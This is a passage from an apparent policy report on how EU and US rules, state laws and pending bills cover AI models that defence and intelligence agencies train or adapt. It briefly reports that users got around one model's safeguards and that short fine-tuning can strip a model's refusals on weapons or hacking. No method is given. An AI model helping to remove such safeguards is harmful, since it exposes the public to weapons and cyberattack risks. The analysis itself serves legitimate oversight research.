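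Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to have a limited practical effect. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI without industry, and suppliers may not find it profitable to make a separate version for them. The Act would still cover any ordinary commercial models the agencies buy, because those models are also sold to civilian customers. This market forecast would not hold for a state willing to pay for its own model.

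### Guidance and enforcement since 2024

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exclusion can cover private operators, which is hard to reconcile with Vogiatzoglou's account of the ruling. The guidelines also quote the Court's statement, from a companion judgment on the same day, that a national security measure "cannot render EU law inapplicable", but do not explain how the two positions are compatible. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines emphasise a narrow reading of the exclusions. They are not binding. They interpret the Act's list of prohibited practices, which applies to AI systems, so they leave open how Article 2(3) treats a general-purpose AI model.

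The Commission's separate *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding either. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those providers' duties with fines, so a dispute over a defence contractor's model could now arise, though the Commission would first have to learn that the model existed. As of December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3). Enforcement elsewhere in the Act has been slow to start. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced action on the forbidden practices, a year after those rules took effect.

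## The separate US federal rules for national security systems

The United States has no general AI law from which to exempt its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its federal rules on government AI are mostly White House instructions to agencies. One set covers national security systems, a category of government computer system that Congress defined in an information security law, and the other covers the rest of the government's AI. No published rule in either set requires an agency to report a training run.

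### The definition in the statute

Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), defines which information systems used or operated by an agency, or run on its behalf by a contractor or other organisation, are national security systems. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence, code-making and code-breaking for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission. Systems for routine administration do not count as critical, and the definition quoted by NIST, the federal standards agency, gives payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if the agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information.

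The definition of a national security system depends on the system, not on the agency that owns it. A classified network at the State Department qualifies, for example, but the Defense Department's payroll system does not. For a training run, the relevant system would be the computing cluster. A cluster that trains a model on intercepted messages clearly qualifies. A military cluster that trains a model on unclassified records to forecast demand for spare parts probably does not, because the definition excludes routine applications such as logistics. Running the same training on a permanently classified network would bring it under the national security rules. An agency therefore has some control over which rules apply, although it needs a lawful reason to classify the information.

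Unlike the EU AI Act's exemption, the American definition does not require a system to serve defence exclusively, and it applies regardless of who made the model. The same commercial chatbot is subject to the civilian rules when the Department of Agriculture uses it but exempt from them when it runs on a classified military network.

### What M-25-21 requires and whom it leaves out

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, set the civilian rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum covers AI that agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. Most must also send OMB a yearly inventory of their AI uses and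 post a public version.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment that summarises the training data. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally publishes a summary.

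None of this applies to AI used as a component of a national security system. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that OMB put the same exclusion in its companion memorandum on buying AI, and that the Biden administration's memoranda had it too. M-25-21 then adds exclusions for particular agencies, which apply even to their ordinary, unclassified systems:

| Duty for ordinary systems | Civilian agencies | Defense Department | Intelligence agencies |
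|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List the most important AI uses in a published strategy | Larger agencies only | No | No |
| Send OMB a yearly inventory of AI uses | Yes | No | No |
| Test and assess high-impact AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report waivers for high-impact AI to OMB | Yes | Yes | No |

If the Defense Department used a model on an unclassified network to screen job applicants, it would have to test the model but would not have to list it in an inventory. An intelligence agency would not have to do either.

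M-25-21 has two further limits that matter for training. It uses a statutory definition of "agency" that leaves out government-owned facilities run by contractors, including "laboratories engaged in national defense research and production". The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore are run this way. Such a laboratory does not have to write its own compliance plan, though a model it builds for the Energy Department could still count as AI developed on an agency's behalf. The memorandum also does not cover the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop particular applications for an agency. A laboratory that trained a general-purpose scientific model for no particular application could argue that this was research.

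Repealing all of these exclusions would not necessarily give OMB much information about training, because the inventory lists uses of AI, not training runs or FLOP. If the tax authority trained a large model and never used it, there might be nothing to list, although OMB writes the detailed instructions and could ask for more. The rule on sharing goes further. Agencies must share custom-built models, including their weights, with the rest of the government once an application is in active use, unless the law or a security risk prevents it. Other agencies might therefore not learn of a civilian agency's model until it was in use.

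### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB explains that other policies govern national security systems, such as the Defense Department's strategy on responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the military directive on autonomous weapons. The footnote does not mention the most important policy then in force, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies NSM-25 as applying mainly to the government, not to companies. Under an accompanying framework, agencies had to list their high-impact uses of AI each year and send the list to the president's national security adviser. No civilian regulator was entitled to these lists.

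On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The guidance presumably included the framework, so the duty to send that yearly list has probably lapsed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single vendors. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new memorandum removed safeguards.

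NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which means the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. It sets out four "pillars" of policy:

- Adoption: agencies should get the most advanced commercial models to their staff without delay.
- Adaptation: they should adjust commercial or open-source AI to their own needs.
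- Assurance: the AI they use must be reliable and controllable, and no supplier may be able to switch it off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

NSPM-11 permits agencies to train models under its provisions on adaptation. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, agencies may customise AI themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". NSPM-11 sets no limit on the size of such a project and does not require the agency to notify anyone or obtain approval. The agency must share the result with other national security agencies where possible, so those agencies would tend to find out about it.

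The order of preference is to buy first and build second. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives a reason to expect agencies to follow it. In it, Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, writes that the government depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". If that is right, an American agency is more likely to retrain a company's model than to train one of comparable ability from scratch. The permission to build could matter more later, since NSPM-11 also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities.

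### The governance policy and the classified annex

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The committee is an interagency body that sets security standards for these systems. A classified annex on sensitive matters was due by the same date.

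Neither document appears to be public as of December 2026. The committee may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the policy without publishing it. Under NSPM-11, agencies are expected to publish some other documents, such as a strategy on AI risk, but the memorandum has no such wording for the governance policy. The annex might already require an agency to send the White House a detailed account of every training run, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

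NSPM-11 does not specify who will receive the reports. It names recipients only for reports on exceptions to a rule on terminating suppliers' contracts, which go to the president's science and national security advisers. The committee's membership gives a better clue. One week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee with four members, who act for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The Commerce Department, which collected companies' reports on training under the Biden administration, can only recommend an adviser.

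OMB is therefore the only civilian body with a formal role in writing the policy, and it may receive some of the reports. Under NSPM-12, OMB also oversees compliance with policies on national security systems at civilian agencies, except agencies and offices in the intelligence community. If the AI policy follows the same division, OMB would check the State Department's classified systems but not those of the Defense Department or the NSA.

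NSPM-12 requires every agency, including military ones, to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the NSA director. The inventory need only give the number of the agency's systems, divided into national security systems and others. A new training cluster could appear as an increase of one in that number, with no indication of its purpose.

NSPM-11 calls for a policy on "AI use", which may not cover training, whereas M-25-21 covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. The committee and OMB must also make the policy as consistent as appropriate with rules such as M-25-21. That would bring in useful practices, such as testing before deployment and impact assessments. But M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from its inventory, so a policy that followed it exactly would not require an inventory from the agencies most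 likely to train models in secret.

### Executive Order 14409

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on companies' models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models reach that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

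The order describes a voluntary framework with no licensing requirement. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This arrangement gives the government later notice than the duty to report planned training under Executive Order 14110, but may let it examine models more closely. The new threshold measures a model's ability, not the computation used to train it, so the NSA can apply it only once there is a model to test. The government can then examine the model itself. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service expects that participants may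 face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of simulated attacks on it. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

The order does not define "developer", so an agency could perhaps submit its own model. The agency would have little reason to, because the framework deals with what happens before a model is released, and a secret model is not released. If the NSA trained the model, the NSA's own director would decide whether it was covered.

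### The framework since August

The administration finished the framework at the start of August 2026 and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but the list of trusted partners remained undisclosed.

Most of what is known about the framework's content comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", in the words of a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026),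 and this incentive does not work on Chinese developers.

In October Conner listed further unknowns, including who could see the document and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allied governments, like the American public, therefore cannot tell how the NSA judges a company's model or whether it applies the same test to its own models.

### The export-control letters

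Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could also compel a company to act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to prevent any foreign national from using its new model Fable 5. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a more dangerous model, and had added safeguards. Commerce cited reports that users could get around those safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access worldwide. The government let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

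HSF Kramer links the episode to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters. The department uses these letters to require a single exporter to get a licence for a particular product, without publishing a rule that applies to everyone. The chipmaker Nvidia received one in 2025 over sales to China. HSF Kramer says the June action was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model, and Anthropic is the only AI developer it names as a target.

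Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress, though he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security, a law and policy site, had argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without a basis in statute. Export controls rest on existing law, but Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing, so no court tested whether that law extends this far. "Licensing" is a strong word for one set of controls that lasted 18 days and one request that a company accepted. Even so, the episode gives developers a reason to show the government their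 next models early.

These powers do not reveal a state training programme, because export controls concern foreign access, and an agency that keeps a model on its own classified network gives no foreigner access to it.

### What each side learns about the other

If the NSA trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on its own classified cluster, M-25-21 would not apply, because the cluster is a national security system. NSPM-11 would permit the project if no commercial product was suitable, and the agency might have to report it under an unpublished policy. The system might also appear in the yearly inventory, which would go to the NSA director.

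A company that did the same would have no federal duty to announce the training run either, because no published federal rule has replaced the Biden-era one. The difference would come once the model was ready to test, when the company would be under pressure to let the government examine it, answer questions about how it was made and perhaps delay its release. Civilian officials would take part, since the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security helped design the framework, but the NSA director would decide whether the model was covered.

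Information about powerful models therefore moves mainly from companies to the security agencies. The published rules give civilian bodies no comparable access to models that those agencies train themselves. The NSA director judges companies' models, receives the inventories of national security systems, and also runs an agency that NSPM-11 allows to develop its own AI.

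## Whether US state laws and bills in Congress reach government training

California, New York and Illinois require more information from AI developers than any federal rule now in force, but they cannot make a federal agency report a training run. Their laws probably do not cover federal agencies, and the Constitution would stop the states from enforcing them against one. The states have more power over an agency's contractors. Congress can regulate federal agencies, and one pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a civilian official notice of some models that companies build for secret work.

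### Whom the state laws bind

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". New York's RAISE Act binds "a person who has trained" such a model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois definitions closely track those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the Illinois law almost certainly binds a "person" as well.

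American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government unless the legislature shows otherwise. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to hold that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure for challenging patents. California courts apply a similar rule to state statutes, reading general words to exclude public bodies if covering them would interfere with sovereign powers. The revenue test for the heavier duties also fits agencies badly, since Congress funds them and most have little revenue in the ordinary sense.

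SB 53 may reach a national laboratory that a contractor runs. The Energy Department owns the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, but a private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security LLC, runs it under contract. That company is plainly a person, so it would meet SB 53's definition if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, even though the government owned the machines and paid for the work. The Army Research Laboratory would not meet the definition because the Army runs it itself.

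It is harder to tell whether these laws cover state universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium that serves the state's universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 has no such exemption. The University of California's governing board is a corporation under the state constitution, which suggests that it is a person under SB 53. But the board is also an arm of the state, so the presumption against covering public bodies applies, and a court could rule either way.

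New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A training run at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland would be outside it for that reason alone.

### Allowances for federal work

SB 53 makes several allowances for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer's risk assessments need not treat a lawful military operation as a danger. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. The broadest allowance is that the Act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

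A contractor in New York or Illinois cannot assume that its state's law includes all of these allowances. If a state law has no clause on federal contracts, the contractor has to argue that the Constitution or a federal secrecy law overrides its duty to the state.

### Intergovernmental immunity

Intergovernmental immunity is the rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly. It comes from the Supremacy Clause, which places federal law above state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the national bank because a state able to tax a federal institution could destroy it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including Army bases, to obtain state air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly authorised the requirement.

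Congress can authorise states to regulate federal agencies, as it did in 1977 when it amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities follow state permit rules. It has passed nothing similar for AI, so the Defense Department could ignore SB 53 even if California rewrote the law to cover the department by name.

Contractors have much less protection than the government itself. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let the state tax companies that ran federal atomic facilities there, including work at Los Alamos. It held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two are too closely connected to count as separate entities. Livermore's operator would probably fail that test too.

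*North Dakota v. United States* (1990) is the closest precedent for a reporting rule. North Dakota required suppliers to file monthly reports on liquor they brought into the state, including liquor for military bases. The Court upheld the requirement because it applied to the suppliers, not the government, and did not single out suppliers who dealt with the government. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a state law that failed the second condition. The law discriminated against the government's contractors by making it easier for people working for them at the Hanford nuclear site to win compensation for illness. SB 53 meets the second condition because it applies equally to companies with and without federal customers.

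A state can still overstep its authority by telling a contractor how to do its federal work. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a builder to hold a state licence for work on an Air Force base, because federal officials had already judged the builder fit for the job. The federal appeals court that covers California applied the same idea in *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), striking down a state law on cleaning up a former nuclear test site because the law dictated how Boeing did its work for the Energy Department.

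Under these cases, a duty to report is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to obtain permission. SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own published safety framework falls between the two, because it could affect how a company trains a model for the government. A contractor could also object if New York treated its disclosure statement as a condition of taking federal work. Some military bases are further protected because they are federal enclaves, where state laws passed after the state gave up jurisdiction generally do not apply.

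### A Californian company with an intelligence contract

Suppose a San Francisco company that earns more than $500 million a year trains a model commissioned by an intelligence agency, using 2 x 10^26 FLOP on its own cluster, and then delivers the weights. SB 53's coverage does not depend on a model's purpose, so the company is a large frontier developer and must meet all the Act's duties unless one of the allowances applies.

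The first duty is to publish a safety framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. The company can describe its procedures in general terms without mentioning the agency. If it also sells chatbots, it has probably published a framework already.

The report on the new model is a more serious problem. The company must publish it by the time a third party, such as the agency, gets the model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company, among other things. The company could redact the details, but publishing even a redacted report would reveal that a new model existed.

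The agency can prevent disclosure under SB 53 through its contract with the company. If the contract forbids the company to disclose the model's existence, that term strictly conflicts with the duty to publish, and the duty does not apply. The same term would excuse the company from telling the state's emergency office if someone stole the weights and people died as a result. An intelligence agency would almost certainly insist on such a term. What state officials learn therefore depends on a contract that federal officials write and the state cannot read, and the state would have no record that the company was relying on the exception.

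Without the contract clause, the company would have a weaker case. The duty to report resembles the one in *North Dakota*, so intergovernmental immunity probably would not excuse the company from it. Federal secrecy law would excuse the company from reporting classified facts, because a contractor that publishes them breaks its security obligations and may commit a crime, and a state cannot require what federal law forbids. California could still enforce the duty for facts that were confidential but not classified, so the clause matters most for sensitive but unclassified contracts.

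If the agency kept the weights throughout, the company would have supplied nothing and might have no report to publish. Either way, SB 53 would not require advance notice of the run.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It uses the same threshold as the state laws, but it would apply to "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive the reports.

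The bill neither exempts federal agencies nor names them. It could cover them, since "entity" is broader than "person" and an agency that buys chips and electricity from other states arguably operates in interstate commerce. But the model itself must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which hardly describes one that never leaves a classified network. The heavier duties also depend on gross revenue. The attorney general would enforce the penalties, so the Justice Department would have to sue another part of the government. The bill therefore probably does not cover an agency that trains a model for itself.

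It does reach contractors, and it handles secret work differently from SB 53. A developer must normally publish a report when it deploys a model. If it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security", it must still report, but it may postpone publication until the model's first ordinary deployment if it sends the report to the under secretary no later than the secret deployment.

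The San Francisco company would therefore have to tell Commerce about the model even if the public never heard of it. The report would cover the model's intended use and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the company's framework. The company could redact the published version for national security, but the under secretary would get the full text.

Commerce would still learn about models late, because the duty to report begins at deployment rather than at the start of training. Handing a model over mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so an agency could test one for months before a report was due. The bill also sets no clearance requirement for the officials who read these reports. Commerce belongs to the same executive branch as the intelligence agencies, so a president who wanted to keep information from the department could probably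 find a way.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, the bill excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Commerce therefore could not suspend an agency's lawful use of a model, however dangerous, though it might act if a contractor were losing control of one. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, the export-control letter that shut down access to Anthropic's models in June would have been open to challenge if the government's real reason was such a risk.

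The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### The two other bills

The American AI Security Act, still a proposal, was introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 18 September 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) presents the bill as a challenge to the administration's voluntary framework. As described there, the bill would not cover government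 training, because a duty triggered by release does not affect an agency that never releases its model. It would also give civilian regulators no new information.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law either.

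These aims do not settle whether the ban would apply to the Pentagon. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe would make little sense if the armed forces could build the forbidden system, which is a reason to read it broadly. But if it prohibits conduct by any "person", courts would usually presume that it excludes federal agencies, and criminal penalties do not work against an agency. To remove doubt, Congress would need to name federal agencies expressly, as it did in air pollution law.

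### Preemption of the state laws

Congress can also preempt state laws by passing a federal statute that displaces them, but it has not done so for frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts. In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Mills reports that he also threatened in the order to withhold federal funds from states whose rules conflicted with federal aims. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the task force has to persuade a court.

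In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a wider draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this preemption could displace all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

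The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no time limit. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI and what state governments buy. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

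This exchange would probably increase civilian oversight of models that contractors train for the government, because Commerce would receive reports that a federal contract can block under SB 53. The states would lose the little they could learn about these models. The bill would let their attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk, but not the reports on confidential deployments.

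## Models that companies supply or adapt for defence and intelligence agencies

American defence and intelligence agencies rely heavily on AI companies that also sell to the public, so civilian regulators often already know about the underlying model. They are less likely to know what the company or the agency does to the model afterwards, which can range from nothing to a complete new training run.

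### Four arrangements

An agency can use a commercial model unchanged, as any business customer would. The company has done all the training and normally keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's. The company still has all its duties to civilian regulators, and the agency does no training, so there is no new run to report.

A company can also supply a government edition under terms that permit work its public terms forbid, and it may remove software that blocks suspicious requests. Neither change uses training compute, so neither affects whether the model meets a legal compute threshold. The company keeps its duties for the underlying model, but a copy of the weights often runs on a closed government network that the company cannot monitor.

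Some agencies want a model trained further on their own data, such as intelligence reports or maintenance records. The original developer, a contractor or the agency's own staff may do this training. It produces new weights, which may contain secrets because models can memorise passages from their training data, so the agency will usually want to hold them. The original developer still has its duties for the original model, but whether anyone has duties for the new version depends on how the law treats modified models.

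An agency can also hire a contractor to train a model from scratch. The contract determines who keeps the weights, and regulators may never learn that the model exists.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Civilian duties that remain | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, unchanged | The company | The company or its cloud provider | All the company's duties | The CDC's use of Claude in 2025 |
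| Government edition | The company | The agency or its contractor, often on a closed network | The company's duties for the underlying model | Claude Gov |
| Model trained further on government data | The developer, a contractor or the agency | Usually the agency | The developer's duties for the original; others only if the law counts the result as new | Defense Llama |
| Model trained to order | A contractor | Probably the agency | The contractor's, unless an exemption or the contract removes them | None known |

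### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts covered access to language models, cloud infrastructure and software that lets a model carry out several steps by itself, as Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). These terms are consistent with supplying ready-made models, either unchanged or in a government edition. Anthropic received its two-year contract in July 2025.

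Claude Gov is the best-documented government edition, because a lawsuit made many of its details public. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it as a set of dedicated models for national security users, which the department has used since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

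The commercial version of a model can be a poor fit for government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the civilian public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to solve the problem.

Claude Gov may also have had some further training. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said they refused less often when handling classified material and were better at languages important to national security. Companies usually make both changes through training, but neither requires secret government data.

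In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. According to Vincent, they agreed to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements resemble government editions because they combine closed networks with broad permission, but they are not evidence that anyone changed the models' weights.

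There is less evidence of further training on government data. In November 2024 Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 trained further on material such as military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the US defence department was rolling out "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026. Tuning normally means changing a model's weights, but people also use the word loosely for giving a model special instructions or access to military documents.

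There appears to be no public evidence that an American agency has ordered a large general-purpose model trained from scratch. This is only weak evidence that none has, because an agency would probably keep such a contract secret. Cost would not rule it out, since renting the 32,000 chips that can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would cost about $138 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. That is less than the ceiling of a single 2025 award, although it excludes staff, data, failed experiments and secure buildings. A stronger reason to doubt that such models exist is that agencies can already get the leading commercial models on their own networks.

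### When further training makes a new model

European and Californian regulators use different tests for a modified model, and either test can cover a training run that the other misses.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, anyone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the FLOP used to train the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure and the original model poses systemic risk, the guidelines use one third of the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

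California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. The duty to publish a report also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model, but the Act does not define that phrase.

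Suppose a company trained a model with 9 x 10^25 FLOP, and the army then wants it trained further on military data with another 2 x 10^25 FLOP. About 6,500 of the chips described earlier could do the extra training in 90 days.

If the company does this work itself, the total training compute rises to 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP. The original was not a frontier model under California's SB 53, but the military version is, so the company has to comply with the law unless its federal contract conflicts with it. In the EU, the company already had duties for the original, and the military version probably counts as part of the same model, since the same provider trained both.

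If a separate contractor does the extra training, it uses 22% of the original model's training compute. This is below the EU's one-third threshold, so the contractor does not become a provider. But if the contractor cannot know or estimate the original figure, it has to use a substitute threshold of 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, and its training run is six times that. It would then count as the provider of a new model only because the first company kept its compute figure secret. In California, the contractor is probably not a frontier developer, because SB 53 defines one by the compute that person has used or intends to use, and the contractor has used only 2 x 10^25 FLOP.

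These duties might still not apply, either because of the EU's defence exclusion or because they cover only providers that place a model on the market. They probably would not apply if the army's own staff did the training and kept the resulting model.

Most adaptations are far too small to count under either test. Retraining Llama 3.1 on 100 billion word fragments, as in the earlier example, uses less than 1% of the FLOP used to train the model originally. An agency would need about 5 trillion fragments to reach one third. An intelligence agency might have that much intercepted text, but few other agencies would.

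Both tests measure the amount of computation, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A short round of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking. The law may therefore treat a military version as the same model the company reported, even though the safety results in that report no longer reflect how it behaves.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

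Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the usage rules for a government version of Claude. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff and contractors. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

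Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

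Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael added technical objections. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained the last point, saying that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. He also complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press.

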